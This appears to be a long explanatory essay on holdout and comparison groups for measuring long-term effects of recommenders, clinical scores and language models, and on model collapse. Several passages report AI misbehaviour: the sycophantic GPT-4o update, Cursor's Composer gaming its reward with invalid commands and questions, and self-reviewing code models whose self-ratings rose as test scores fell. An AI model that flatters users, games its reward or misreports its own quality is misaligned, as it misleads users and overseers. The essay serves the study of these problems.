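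Two months may be too short to find the exceptions, some of which concern the quality of what people see. Facebook kept a random group of users on a version of its feed that lacked some quality controls, mainly those against clickbait and pages built to carry advertisements. After one month these users were more active by most measures and saw about 0.4 per cent more posts and other items, so a short test would have favoured removing the controls. After two years, however, they were less active than other users.

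YouTube had a similar result when it lowered the ranking of videos it classed as "trashy" or tabloid-style. Watch time was down 0.5 per cent after three weeks, but after three months it was higher than in a holdout group. An early measurement can also have the right direction but be far off in size. At the music service Pandora, the effects of changing the number of advertisements could be more than twice as large after a year as after two months.

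Xu, Duan and Huang (2018), in *SQR*, warn from experience at LinkedIn that most long-term holdouts end "without any learning". They recommend such holdouts only for a clear purpose, such as testing a feature that people take time to discover, or checking that a large gain will last before including it in financial forecasts.

Small holdout groups also give imprecise results. If a company puts a share q of a fixed number of users in the holdout, the variance of the comparison is proportional to 1/(q(1 − q)). The standard error is therefore 2.3 times as large with a 5 per cent holdout as with an even split, and 3.6 times as large with a 2 per cent holdout.

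According to Statsig's *Don’t be a Holdout holdout*, Facebook's product teams hold out between 1 and 5 per cent of users for six months, then release them and choose a new group. This keeps the comparison current, but would miss an effect that takes two years to appear. *Validation of massively-parallel adaptive testing using dynamic control matching* (2023) describes the drawbacks of a permanent group. The comparison is between today's system and an increasingly old one, so it cannot easily show whether the latest change helped. If a company keeps using the same group to choose between changes, it may also select those that suit the group's chance characteristics.

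In *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2023) built a model to predict long-term effects from short tests on WeChat, the Chinese messaging and social media service. The model uses several measures of search activity in the first few weeks to predict the next week's, then uses that prediction to predict the week after, and so on. They checked it against two long experiments on WeChat's search function. In a seven-week test with 1.3 million users, the model used two weeks of data to predict an effect of 1.347 in week seven. The actual effect was 1.278.

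The other test, with 3.6 million users, lasted 20 weeks. A panel of trending topics seemed to encourage searching for about seven weeks, but the effect declined after week eight and WeChat did not launch the feature. Across both tests, the model reduced bias, or average error in one direction, by 59.8 per cent compared with simpler methods. But in the 20-week test its mean squared error, which also rises when predictions are erratic, was higher than that from assuming the early effect would continue (0.233 against 0.106 with eight weeks of data).

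The model also assumes that early behaviour captures every way a feature will matter later. Huang and colleagues could test its predictions only because WeChat had run two long experiments, the only ones of their kind on its search function in the period they studied. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that there is "no substitute for a well-run long-term experiment", even for checking the shortcuts.

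### People who leave

An experiment can give misleading results if it measures only the people who remain. Suppose a streaming service adds more advertisements, and a fifth of the affected users leave. If the others click on as many advertisements as before, the average number of clicks per active user is unchanged, although total clicks have fallen by a fifth.

*Efficient Multi-Cohort Inference for Long-Term Effects and Lifetime Value* (Simionato, Tonon and colleagues, 2026) simulated this problem using two weeks of click records from 41,768 users. The simulation added an artificial effect that increased clicks at first but also drove people away. The average user who stayed made 0.32 more clicks in the short term and 0.02 more in the long term, but expected future clicks per original user, including those who left, fell by 0.70. A company can avoid the mistake by counting everyone it originally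 assigned to each group and recording zero clicks for those who left.

Even a test that counts departures correctly can mislead, because the mix of users takes time to change. *Retention Induced Biases in a Recommendation System with Heterogeneous Users* (Ma, 2024) models a service that people continually join and leave. Its recommendations have a quality score of 75 per cent for one group of users and 25 per cent for another. A new algorithm lowers the first group's score to 70 per cent and raises the second's to 44 per cent.

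Ma's equations imply that a short test would show average quality rising from 62.5 to 63.7 per cent, and the share of users leaving in each period falling from 14.1 to 13.6 per cent. But in the long run, the service would have 3.5 per cent fewer users than under the old algorithm, and average quality would be only 61.1 per cent. The group with poor recommendations grows quickly at first, while the losses from the larger group build up slowly. The number of users stays above its old level until the seventh period, so a company that ended the test before then would conclude that the new algorithm was better.

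To detect this, a company would have to continue the comparison until both groups stabilized, and randomly assign new users to the two groups. A holdout group that never took in new members would gradually shrink to the most loyal users.

### The case against withholding a useful score

A doctor who ignores a useful score seems to be putting other people's interests before the patient's. Held-out patients can still have any treatment, but their doctors know less about who needs it. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues argue that in many circumstances it would be unethical not to have a holdout group, because the alternatives do more harm. They reason that an outdated or biased score affects everyone, while a holdout group limits the harm to its own members.

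This reply fails when every patient must have the score. In the cost formula, k₁ is then infinite, and the researchers concede that doctors would have to accept a less accurate score. The argument is most persuasive for conditions such as tooth decay, which are not life-threatening and can often be identified by doctors without a score.

It is also weak when there are few patients, because the best holdout size is always larger than the number needed to train a score that matches ordinary care. If training such a score took 5,000 people and a hospital expected to see only 8,000 before the next update, most of its patients would have to go without the score.

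Chislett, Aslett and colleagues (2024) explain in *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* that consent does not settle whether keeping patients outside the system is ethical. Volunteers differ from other patients, so a score trained on them may be less accurate for groups that rarely volunteer. Choosing patients at random without asking them gives better data but takes away their choice. And even if patients agree, a doctor may not be justified in exposing them to serious harm.

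Chislett and colleagues suggest that holdout groups may be trivial on a social media site that predicts clicks on advertisements, because the predictions do not affect anyone's well-being. Facebook's experiment is harder to dismiss as trivial, because the company withheld protection from clickbait for two years.

### When the system's lessons reach the holdout group

Doctors who see scores for most of their patients may learn which kinds of people are at high risk, and then treat similar people in the holdout group. Outcomes in the holdout group then improve, so a score trained on that group will underestimate the risk for patients whose doctors have not learned this. Comparing scored patients with the holdout group will also make the score seem less useful than it is, because the holdout patients benefit from it indirectly.

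Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues are not very concerned about this. In their view, if doctors' new habits last, they become part of ordinary care, and the next score should start from there. This is reasonable for a stable group of doctors, but less so for a hospital where staff change often. A new doctor might trust a score that was low only because former colleagues had recognised the danger and treated it.

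One solution is to withhold the score from whole hospitals, so that no doctor treats some patients with the score and others without it. Chislett and colleagues warn that this creates a postcode lottery and may produce an unrepresentative sample. Withholding the score by hospital also provides less information, because patients in the same hospital tend to have similar outcomes. By the usual survey formula, m patients from one hospital give as much information about an average as m / (1 + (m − 1)r) independent patients, where r is the correlation between their outcomes. If the 10,271 women in the pre-eclampsia example were split evenly among ten hospitals and r were only 0.01, they would give as much information as about 910 women chosen independently.

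On social networks, the holdout group can also affect everyone else. *Network Experiments with Edge Treatments and Node Outcomes* (2026) considers features that work between two people and are switched off if either is in the holdout group. If a company holds out 10 per cent of users, people in a small test will have the feature with only about 90 per cent of their connections. If the feature's effect is proportional to its use, the test will understate the full effect by about a tenth.

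The company can correct for this by dividing the measured effect by the difference in exposure between the groups. But that does not help if the system changes what other people write. If publishers write headlines to suit the main recommender, held-out users will see those headlines too.

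## Comparison groups for language models in use

Comparing people who use a language model with people who do not can show how the model affects its users, but not whether retraining has changed that effect. To measure both, the developer must randomly assign people from the same pool to three groups: a no-assistant group that does not use the model, a frozen-model group that keeps one unchanged version, and a retrained-model group that receives each new version.

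Suppose that after a year the developer tests how well people in each group, working without help, spot errors in an argument. The no-assistant group scores 62 per cent, the frozen-model group 60 and the retrained-model group 55. The two-point gap between the first two groups is the effect of using an assistant that never changed, and the further five-point drop is the effect of a year of retraining. Without the frozen-model group, the developer would see only a seven-point gap and could not tell how much of it came from retraining.

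The frozen and retrained models must also reach people through the same interface. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026), a report by Microsoft's engineers on a tool that suggests code as programmers type, describes an interface change tested with the model held fixed. The engineers stopped ignored suggestions from reappearing, and the number of suggestions each user dismissed fell by 22.4 per cent. If only one group received such a change, it could easily hide the effect of retraining.

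Updates also bring newer facts and new abilities. To isolate the feedback loop, a developer would need a fourth group whose model gets the same updates, but without any training on users' conversations or ratings. A model frozen in 2026 already contains any effects of earlier loops, so the comparison measures only later drift.

Training on data from everyone in the test also complicates the comparison. *Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests* (2023) explains that if two models both learn from the combined data, neither behaves as it would if all users had it. A frozen model avoids this because it is not retrained, but its users' conversations can still enter the retrained model's data. The company could keep each group's data separate, but Sigerson and colleagues warn that the system in the test may then differ from the one the company later launches. For instance,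 a model that learns from a tenth of a company's users may be worse than one that learns from all of them.

### Which comparisons exist

Companies regularly run short tests of a new model against the current one, and researchers have withheld assistants from people for up to six months. No AI developer appears to have published results from a long-term frozen-model group for a chatbot, let alone from all three groups together, although some may have run such tests privately.

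*Sustained Impact of Agentic Personalisation in Marketing* (2026) describes a trial of an AI system that assembles and sends marketing messages. The trial covered about 8.8 million inactive users of an app, with a tenth kept as a persistent holdout that continued to receive the platform's usual messages. This comparison can show whether the AI system brings more people back, but not whether its later changes helped, because no group stayed on a frozen version.

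Academic trials come closer to the frozen-model comparison when they give people chatbots that differ in one trait. *Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reviews several such trials, including a three-week study of sycophantic chatbots, which flatter people or agree with them too readily, and a four-week study of chatbots that sought a relationship with the user. These trials can show how a trait affects people, but not whether retraining would produce it, because the researchers chose the trait.

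Most of these trials last only weeks, participants drop out, and people may talk differently when they know researchers are recording them. Companies hold most of the long-term records of ordinary use, but Mitchell and colleagues point out that these records alone cannot establish causes.

An effect can change considerably within a few weeks. *AI Persona, Service Consumption, and User Intent Entropy* (2026) reports an 18-day experiment on a chatbot platform that gave some users an assistant with a "relational" persona. The persona increased the number of sessions by 3.4 per cent in the first six days, 25.4 per cent in the next six and 30.4 per cent in the last six. Its effect on total time spent fell from 9.3 per cent to 2.6 per cent. The evidence that the effect on sessions grew is fairly weak, since it passes only a lenient test of significance, but a six-day trial would have missed the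 change.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o over 24 and 25 April 2025, when about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The new version flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed the model's use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings probably amplified the shift. It gave no figures for how much each change contributed.

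Before the launch, results were generally good in both OpenAI's offline tests, which score a model's answers without involving users, and its A/B tests, in which a small number of users tried the new version. Some of the company's expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, though several were more concerned about tone and style than about sycophancy, and OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy. It had to choose between the good test results and a few people's impressions, and it launched the update.

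By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from early usage and internal signals, including user feedback, that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and would weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. OpenAI later promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to block launches over behaviour or personality problems even when A/B results looked good. It also considered an early testing phase for volunteers. Volunteers may have different preferences from other users, so their approval would still need checking against other evidence.

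### Why approval could not expose the problem

Suppose a user describes a weak business plan and asks whether to quit a job to pursue it. One version of a model points out the flaws and gets a thumbs up from 60% of such users. Another version praises the plan and gets a thumbs up from 75%. Training on these ratings moves the model towards praise. In an A/B test that counts ratings, the version that praises the plan then scores 15 percentage points higher.

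That difference is real, because random assignment made the two groups of users alike, but it is a difference in approval, which the training had increased. Testing a million more people would measure the 15 points more precisely, but it would not show how many users resigned and regretted it. A test that is independent of a model trained on approval has to measure something else, such as whether people followed the advice and how that turned out.

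OpenAI's A/B tests also measured side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, but these have similar weaknesses. People may prefer flattery when they see both answers, and they may use a product more because it has got worse. Sigerson and colleagues cite an experiment in which Microsoft deliberately made Bing's search results less relevant. Users put more effort into refining their searches to complete the same tasks, and their return visits fell only gradually.

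OpenAI asked the expert testers to compare the model's behaviour with a better standard, the company's published description of how its models should behave. Their evidence was vague and came from few people. OpenAI trusted the ratings, which were plentiful and precise but less independent.

A frozen-model group would not have solved this by itself, because the A/B test already compared users of the new version with users of the old one. A longer test scored the same way might have kept favouring flattery. Long-term satisfaction is a better measure when people eventually notice the harm, but it would miss those who blame themselves or bad luck for a decision the model encouraged.

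### Products that retrain on live use

Cursor's programming tools run this loop continuously. Its code-completion model, Tab, handles more than 400 million requests a day. In September 2025, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explained the idea behind its reward with a simplified example. The model earns 0.75 when a user accepts a suggestion, loses 0.25 when the user rejects it, and gets nothing if it makes no suggestion. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

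0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore does best by staying silent whenever the chance is below 25 per cent.

Cursor compared the new model with the previous one by the number of suggestions each made and the share that users accepted. Suppose the old model made 100 suggestions and users accepted 30, for a reward of 5. By Cursor's figures, the new model would make 79 suggestions and users would again accept about 30, for a reward of 10.6. Cursor's actual reward is more complicated, but it could rise in the same way.

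Composer, Cursor's larger coding model, has a somewhat better comparison. In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, Jackson and colleagues found that 2.28 per cent more of its edits stayed in users' code and that users sent 3.13 per cent fewer dissatisfied replies. Whether an edit stays in the code is stronger evidence than whether someone accepted it at a glance. But Composer's training also relies on users' responses, which usually arrive within an hour of an edit, so a fault that appears three weeks later comes too late to affect the reward. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become less frequent but more informative as Composer takes on longer tasks, because users will then judge finished work.

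Frequent updates make slow drift very hard to see. If each five-hour cycle ended in a release, Cursor would issue about 1,750 versions a year. Suppose that programmers accept 20 per cent of edits without reading them, and that each version raises this rate by 0.01 per cent of its current value. A test would need about six billion observations per group to have a good chance of detecting the difference between one version and the next. After a year the rate would be 19 per cent higher (1.0001¹⁷⁵⁰ = 1.19), and a comparison with a frozen version would need fewer than 2,000 observations per group.

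A frozen version would also have helped in the two cases where Composer gamed its reward, by issuing invalid commands on hard tasks and by asking questions instead of making risky edits. When the rate of edits falls, the model may have changed, or users may have started giving it different work. If the rate stays level over the same weeks among users of a frozen version, a change in the work is unlikely to be the cause.

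A chain of short tests cannot replace that comparison. Microsoft's engineers improved GitHub Copilot's suggestions in two stages. The first stage cut the text the models generated by 58.93 per cent compared with the original system of three models. The second raised it by 20.98 per cent compared with the first-stage system. If the two effects multiply, the final system generates about half as much text as the original (0.4107 × 1.2098 = 0.497). But the engineers warn that their tests do not establish the cumulative effect, because the two stages had different controls. Users and their work may have changed between the tests, and small losses that neither test could confirm may have added up.

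### Taking AI away from people who use it

In many occupations, few people remain who have never used an AI assistant, so researchers increasingly have to create a no-assistant group by asking users to stop. Zhao, Wang and colleagues did this with 625 American ChatGPT users between May and July 2026 in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026). They randomly assigned 306 users to give up AI assistants for 14 days and 319 for one day.

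People in the 14-day group became less lonely than the others, by 0.10 standard deviations, and reported seeing more people in person. Most had used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks, and some said they had asked family or colleagues questions they would otherwise have asked ChatGPT. The researchers found no significant change in working time, emotional state or general well-being. Two weeks after the ban ended, the 14-day group was still less lonely, by 0.16 standard deviations.

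To keep the groups apart, the researchers paid an $80 bonus to participants who stayed off AI for 14 days. A browser extension blocked 36 assistant websites and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages from any device, but it could not detect the use of other assistants on a phone. Despite these measures, about 19 per cent of those in the 14-day group who finished the study broke the ban. More people dropped out of the one-day group, who had much less money at stake; 74 per cent of them completed the final survey, compared with 86 per cent of the 14-day group. The results were similar when the researchers adjusted for this.

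The trial measured the effect of stopping, which may differ from the effect of never having started. Loneliness fell more among people who had held a ChatGPT account for longer, perhaps because they had built more of their routines around ChatGPT. The participants were also willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which probably excludes those who depend on it most. Zhao and colleagues expect such experiments to become more necessary as the number of people who don't use AI shrinks.

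A ban on AI tools is easier to enforce in a control group for an hour or two than for a year, because nobody could supervise the group closely for that long. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), students worked on supervised computers, and proctors noted anyone who opened an AI tool against the rules.

### Developers who refused to work without AI

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, found in early 2025 that experienced open-source programmers took 19 per cent longer to complete tasks with AI tools than without them, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 per cent. In August 2025 it began a second study with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Developers described each task in advance, and METR then decided at random whether they could use AI for it.

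This time the results pointed towards a speedup. Tasks took 18 per cent less time with AI among the ten developers who had also been in the original study, and 4 per cent less among the 47 new ones. Both results were also consistent with a slowdown of up to 9 per cent. METR (2026) concluded that the data were unreliable, mainly because more developers were declining to take part if they had to do half their work without AI. Between 30 and 50 per cent of participants also said they had kept some tasks out of the study. One avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 hours by hand, and another completed none of the tasks for which METR had forbidden AI.

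If developers withhold the tasks that AI speeds up most, a study will underestimate the time AI saves. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours by hand. AI saves one hour on each of six tasks and eight hours on each of the other four, or 38 per cent of the total time. If the developer submits only the first six, the study finds a saving of 10 per cent. Randomisation makes the comparison fair for the tasks in the study, but the study does not measure the saving on those left out.

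METR had also cut its pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably explains some of the refusals. The original study's result may have had a milder version of the same bias. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant in that study describes holding back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI.

METR is considering shorter experiments with higher pay, and experiments in which it chooses the tasks. Developers could not then withhold tasks, but the tasks may not resemble their normal work. Another option is to bar some developers from using AI on any task. METR expects this to make it even harder to recruit developers who rely on AI, whose results would matter most.

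### Effects on people without the assistant

Comparison groups untouched by AI are also disappearing because AI affects people who do not use it. freeCodeCamp, a programming education site, describes how AI-written meeting notes, documents and code reviews reach colleagues in the control group. If an assistant saves its users four hours a week and clearer notes save each colleague in the control group one hour, a trial will measure a benefit of three hours. If those colleagues instead lose an hour correcting AI-written drafts, the trial will measure a benefit of five hours.

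*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest workplace trial of this kind, which followed 7,137 workers at 66 firms. The firms randomly gave half of them Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into Microsoft's office programs, for six months. Those assigned a licence spent 1.3 fewer hours a week on email. Some of the control group obtained licences anyway, and people in both groups could use ChatGPT, so the trial compared easier access to AI with harder access.

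Dillon and colleagues also estimated that Copilot saved 3.6 hours for people who used it in at least half of the weeks because they had a licence. Their method essentially divides the 1.3 hours by the increase in regular use that the licences caused, which was about 36 percentage points, judging by the two figures. The estimate is right only if a licence made no difference to people who used Copilot less often.

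The median worker had only one close colleague with Copilot, which limited both how much Copilot could affect the control group and what the trial could find. Time in meetings did not change significantly, but a whole team with Copilot might reorganise its meetings in ways that one person cannot. Giving Copilot to entire teams would reveal such changes, but would require many more teams for the same precision.

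*Directional AI Advice* (2026) tested for spillover by checking whether patients without a medical chatbot had different outcomes when their physician also saw patients who had one, and found no sign of it. The evidence from academic writing is less clear. *GenAI-Assisted Writing and Academic Performance* (2025) compared researchers whose papers showed signs of AI assistance with others. After leaving out comparison authors who were already connected to future AI users, it estimated that assistance raised productivity by 81 per cent in 2025. Leaving out comparison authors who had such a connection at any time raised the estimate to 88 per cent. Spillover to co-authors could explain the difference, but so could the change in the comparison group, and the study does not establish how large any spillover could be.

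People in a comparison group formed today without AI assistants still live among AI users. They read web pages that models wrote and answer emails that models drafted. Studying them can show the effect of one person giving up an assistant while everyone else keeps theirs, which may be very different from the effect of nobody having one.

### Keeping an old model running

Some people have chosen to stay with an old model. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025 but restored it for paying subscribers after protests, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). OpenAI reported that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o each day by the time it retired the model for good in February 2026.

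These users would have made a poor frozen-model group, because some had grown attached to GPT-4o's people-pleasing style. If they were lonelier than other users, the old model might have caused it, or lonely people might have been more likely to keep the model. Organisations that keep older models are not a random sample either, and OpenAI offers them those models only for a limited transition period, according to *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*.

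Running old models is expensive. Anthropic reports that the cost and complexity of keeping models available to the public rise roughly in proportion to their number, which is a good reason not to keep every version. A frozen-model group needs only one old version, however often the company updates the model other users get. Freezing a model also preserves its faults. Users kept on the April 2025 version of GPT-4o would have continued to receive its flattery, so a developer would need rules for repairing dangerous behaviour and a record of each repair.

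Businesses that build products on another company's model may not get to decide whether some users stay on the old version for comparison. A second tutorial from freeCodeCamp describes a business that moves all 50 of its customers' workspaces to a new model overnight. Work then improves, but the business can't tell whether the new model was the reason, because no workspace still uses the old one.

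Outside researchers could sometimes run a frozen-model group themselves. OpenAI removed GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT in March 2026 but kept it available through its API, which lets other programs use the model. A university could build a chat program, randomly assign volunteers to GPT-5.1 or to whichever model is newest, and measure outcomes that neither model was trained to improve. The comparison could last only until OpenAI retired GPT-5.1 from the API.

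Anthropic has promised to preserve its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists, so it could test an old model and a new one on the same questions years later. But a comparison group of people who used only the old model during those years would have to be set up in advance.

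## Human-written text kept out of training

A developer can keep some archived human writing out of training and test every version of a model on it to see whether later versions have moved away from how people write. The archived text stays the same, unlike people in a comparison group, who keep changing, partly because they read what models write.

### Measuring distance from human writing

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token. To test a model on human text, researchers look up the probability it gave to each token the writer actually used. The loss for a token is minus the natural logarithm of that probability, so it is 0.69 for a probability of one half and 4.6 for one in a hundred. The average loss over human text estimates the cross-entropy:

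H(P, Q) = H(P) + D(P‖Q)

P stands for the true probabilities of human text and Q for the model's. H(P) is the entropy of the text, the unpredictability that would remain even with a perfect model. D(P‖Q) is the divergence, the extra loss caused by errors in the model's probabilities.

Nobody knows the exact entropy of English, so a single loss score cannot show how far a model is from human writing. But the entropy of a given text is the same for every model. If the first version of a model has a loss of 3.5 on a fixed sample and the fifth has a loss of 3.7, the model's divergence from human writing has grown by about 0.2, apart from chance error.

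Researchers often report perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the cross-entropy. A loss of 3.5 gives a perplexity of 33, which means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 33 equally likely tokens. A loss of 3.7 gives 40. If two versions of a model split text into tokens differently, researchers should compare the total loss on the passage instead.

A rise in perplexity on the held-out text shows that the model has diverged from human writing, but not why. Training a model to answer questions politely can make it worse at predicting encyclopedia articles, even without any model-written text. To attribute the rise to the feedback loop, a developer would need to compare the model with a second one trained the same way but without the model-written text.

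### Why rare words need their own score

Suppose 100 village names each make up one in every 10,000 words of human text, so together they make up 1 per cent of it. The first model gives every word the right probability. A later model gives each village name a hundredth of the right probability and spreads the probability it took from them over the other words.

| Words | Share of human text | Change in loss per word | Effect on average loss |
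|---|---|---|---|
| Village names | 1% | +4.61 | +0.046 |
| All other words | 99% | −0.01 | −0.010 |
| All words | 100% | | +0.036 |

Overall perplexity rises by less than 4 per cent. If the later model were also larger, and its loss on the other words fell by a further 0.04, its average score would improve even though it had almost lost the ability to predict the names. A separate score for the names would show their perplexity rising from 10,000 to a million.

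Researchers should choose rare words from human text, because a list drawn from a model's output would leave out words the model had already stopped producing. They also need a large sample, because a given village name would appear only about ten times in 100,000 words.

Rare words disappear first because a finite sample can miss them. If a model writes 10,000 words and gives a name its correct probability of one in 10,000, there is a 37 per cent chance that the name never appears (0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰). A successor that learned word frequencies only from that text would never produce the name. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) shows that the time a word takes to disappear from a chain of models trained this way is roughly proportional to how often the word occurred in the original text.

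Averages can also hide other kinds of damage. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) tested models on predicting people's occupations from their biographies. As models were repeatedly trained on generated text, the gap between their accuracy for men and for women generally grew before their scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell significantly.

### The first collapse experiments

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) brought the problem to wide attention with *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on wikitext2, a collection of real Wikipedia articles, which reduced the model's perplexity from 115 to 34.

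The researchers then cut the training articles into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model write the next 64 tokens after each block. They used the resulting artificial dataset, which was the same size as the original, to train the next generation of the model. They repeated this for several generations, tested each generation on real articles set aside for testing, and ran the whole experiment five times.

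Without any of the original training data, the models still learned part of the task but lost performance, "from 20 to 28 perplexity points", which could mean that perplexity rose from 20 to 28 or that it rose by between 20 and 28 points. When a random 10 per cent of the original data was mixed into each generation, performance degraded only slightly. But training in this case also ran for ten passes through the data instead of five, so the human text may not explain the whole difference.

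Some of the output clearly showed the decline. Given a passage about medieval church towers to continue, the original model wrote an error-filled paragraph about architecture, while the ninth-generation model listed jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

Every generation of models in the experiment continued passages from real articles, which probably slowed the drift. But the models wrote by searching for highly probable continuations, which would speed up the drift by leaving out rare content, starting in the first round.

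### Replacing data or adding to it

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, questioned the assumption that each generation's output replaces the data before it, since old web pages do not disappear when a new model comes out. They trained small models from scratch on 470 million tokens of children's stories. Each new generation learned either from the previous model's stories alone or from all the stories so far, including the originals. The smallest model, with 9 million parameters, had these losses on the original kind of story:

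| Training data | Generation 1 | Generation 4 | Generation 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated stories replace the old ones | 1.82 | 2.39 | 2.91 |
| The same, with a larger dataset each time | 1.82 | 2.18 | – |
| Generated stories join the old ones | 1.82 | 1.74 | – |

Replacing the data for ten generations roughly tripled perplexity, from 6 to 18. Adding data instead slightly improved the model by the fourth generation. In the middle row, larger datasets of purely generated stories still made the model worse, so the larger amount of data doesn't fully explain the improvement.

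Gerstgrasser and colleagues explain the long-run difference with linear regression, in which a model fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data. If one generation has an expected error of c, then n generations of replacement have an error of c × n. When data accumulate, the error is

c × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

After 100 generations, the error is 100c with replacement and 1.63c with accumulation. With accumulation, it never exceeds 1.65c. Each generation still adds noise, but to a smaller and smaller share of the data.

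Even with accumulation, error rose slowly in a similar experiment with pictures of faces, and the models seemed to stop generating glasses and accessories. In the language experiment, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the "original" children's stories. The experiment could therefore compare the two methods by their drift from a starting dataset, but it did not measure drift from human writing.

### The dispute over what collapse means

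Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions of model collapse in 28 papers. Some define it as a rise in the average loss on real data, which can mean any rise, a catastrophic rise or growth without limit. Others define it as shrinking variety, the loss of rare content or the appearance of content unlike anything real.

Researchers can therefore disagree about whether the same graph shows collapse. In one experiment with an image generator, error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The researchers who ran it called this collapse because error had risen, but Gerstgrasser and colleagues disagreed because error had stopped rising. Schaeffer and colleagues made the same argument about a 2023 version of the wikitext2 experiment. Perplexity rose at first, then fell and settled between 12.5 and 50 per cent above the first model's, which would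 not count as collapse under a definition that requires unlimited growth.

They conclude that average loss is unlikely to rise catastrophically when real and generated data accumulate together. They also calculate that, in a simple model that copies word frequencies from one generation to the next, the time to total collapse is proportional to the amount of data multiplied by its entropy. For the public text on the internet, this implies trillions of generations.

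That calculation is about when only one word remains. Suresh and colleagues' result implies that a word occurring five times could vanish within a few generations, even in a dataset of trillions of words. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that rare content will be lost and say nobody knows how much or how fast. Schaeffer was also one of the lead researchers on the accumulation study, so the 2025 paper is not an outside assessment of it.

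Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, reply that the long timescale assumes abundant data, which many languages lack. They used GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, to measure the perplexity of sentences in several languages, then added generated sentences to the sample. Perplexity shifted most for languages with less data. The evidence is preliminary, as they say, because it shows how the mixture of text changed, not how a model retrained on it would behave.

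### Fresh human text and replayed outputs

Later theory makes the value of human text more exact. Wang, Niu and Li (2026), in *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?*, study models that train on all past data plus a new batch in each round, of which a share α comes from the real source. Suppose that with only real data, a model's error would shrink in proportion to n^(−p), where n is the amount of data. They prove that after t rounds the error is at most proportional to

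t^(−min(p, α))

with an extra logarithmic factor when p and α are equal. If p is 0.5 and 60 per cent of each batch is real, this limit falls to a tenth of its starting value after 100 rounds. If only a tenth of each batch is real, it is still at 63 per cent. A steady supply of human text therefore prevents collapse in this model, but recovery may be very slow. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) is more pessimistic, and states that even a small proportion of generated data can cause collapse.

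In *Language Generation with Replay*, Racca, Valko and Sanyal (2026) ask whether a learner can succeed when its own outputs come back as examples. In their game, an opponent picks a hidden language, an infinite set of valid strings, and reveals its strings one at a time. The opponent can also replay anything the learner has produced, including its mistakes. The learner wins if it eventually produces only valid strings that it has not yet seen.

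If the learner must succeed after the same number of different examples for every language, replay does not change which sets of languages can be learned. If the number may depend on the language, replay makes some otherwise learnable sets unlearnable. If the learner must name a whole language that contains no invalid strings, replay can make it fail even when there are finitely many candidates.

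A learner can ignore any example that matches one of its earlier outputs, much as a developer might delete known model text from training data. But if almost all the examples are the learner's own outputs, this leaves it nothing new to learn from. Racca and colleagues solve this problem in the first version of the game by restricting what the learner produces early on. Their opponent chooses the worst possible examples, so the results do not predict how quickly real models would drift.

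### Models that review their own code

*When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (Song, Cai and Zhao, 2026) tested whether checking generated data before training on it removes the need for human text. The study ran four code-writing models through five rounds. In each round, the current model wrote programs, a filter selected 5,000 of them, and the model trained on those. One filter kept programs that compiled, meaning a computer could translate them into runnable form. Another kept the quarter that the model itself rated best.

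Every model ended below its starting score with every filter. Qwen2.5-Coder, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, initially solved 37.2 per cent of HumanEval+, a set of programming problems with automatic tests. After five rounds, it solved 4.3 per cent with no filter, 9.8 per cent with the compilation filter and 12.2 per cent with a filter based on its own ratings. On MBPP+, another set of problems, its score fell from 58.2 per cent to 8.2, 12.7 and 7.1 per cent respectively.

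In the clearest failure, a model's ratings of its own programs rose while its test results fell. Song and colleagues explain why filtering programs by the model's own approval stops working. If the model writes program c with probability p(c) and approves it with probability r(c), then c's probability among the approved programs is p(c)r(c)/Z, where Z makes these probabilities sum to one. When r(c) is the same for every program the model is likely to write, it cancels out and the filter has no effect.

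The researchers conclude that stable training needs outside verification, but their results are stronger evidence of the decline than of the remedy. Self-review gave the best final HumanEval+ score for three of the four models, and the compilation filter did not check whether a program did what it was supposed to. But only problems from outside the loop showed that the models were getting worse while their own ratings improved.

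### Text that slows drift and text that measures it

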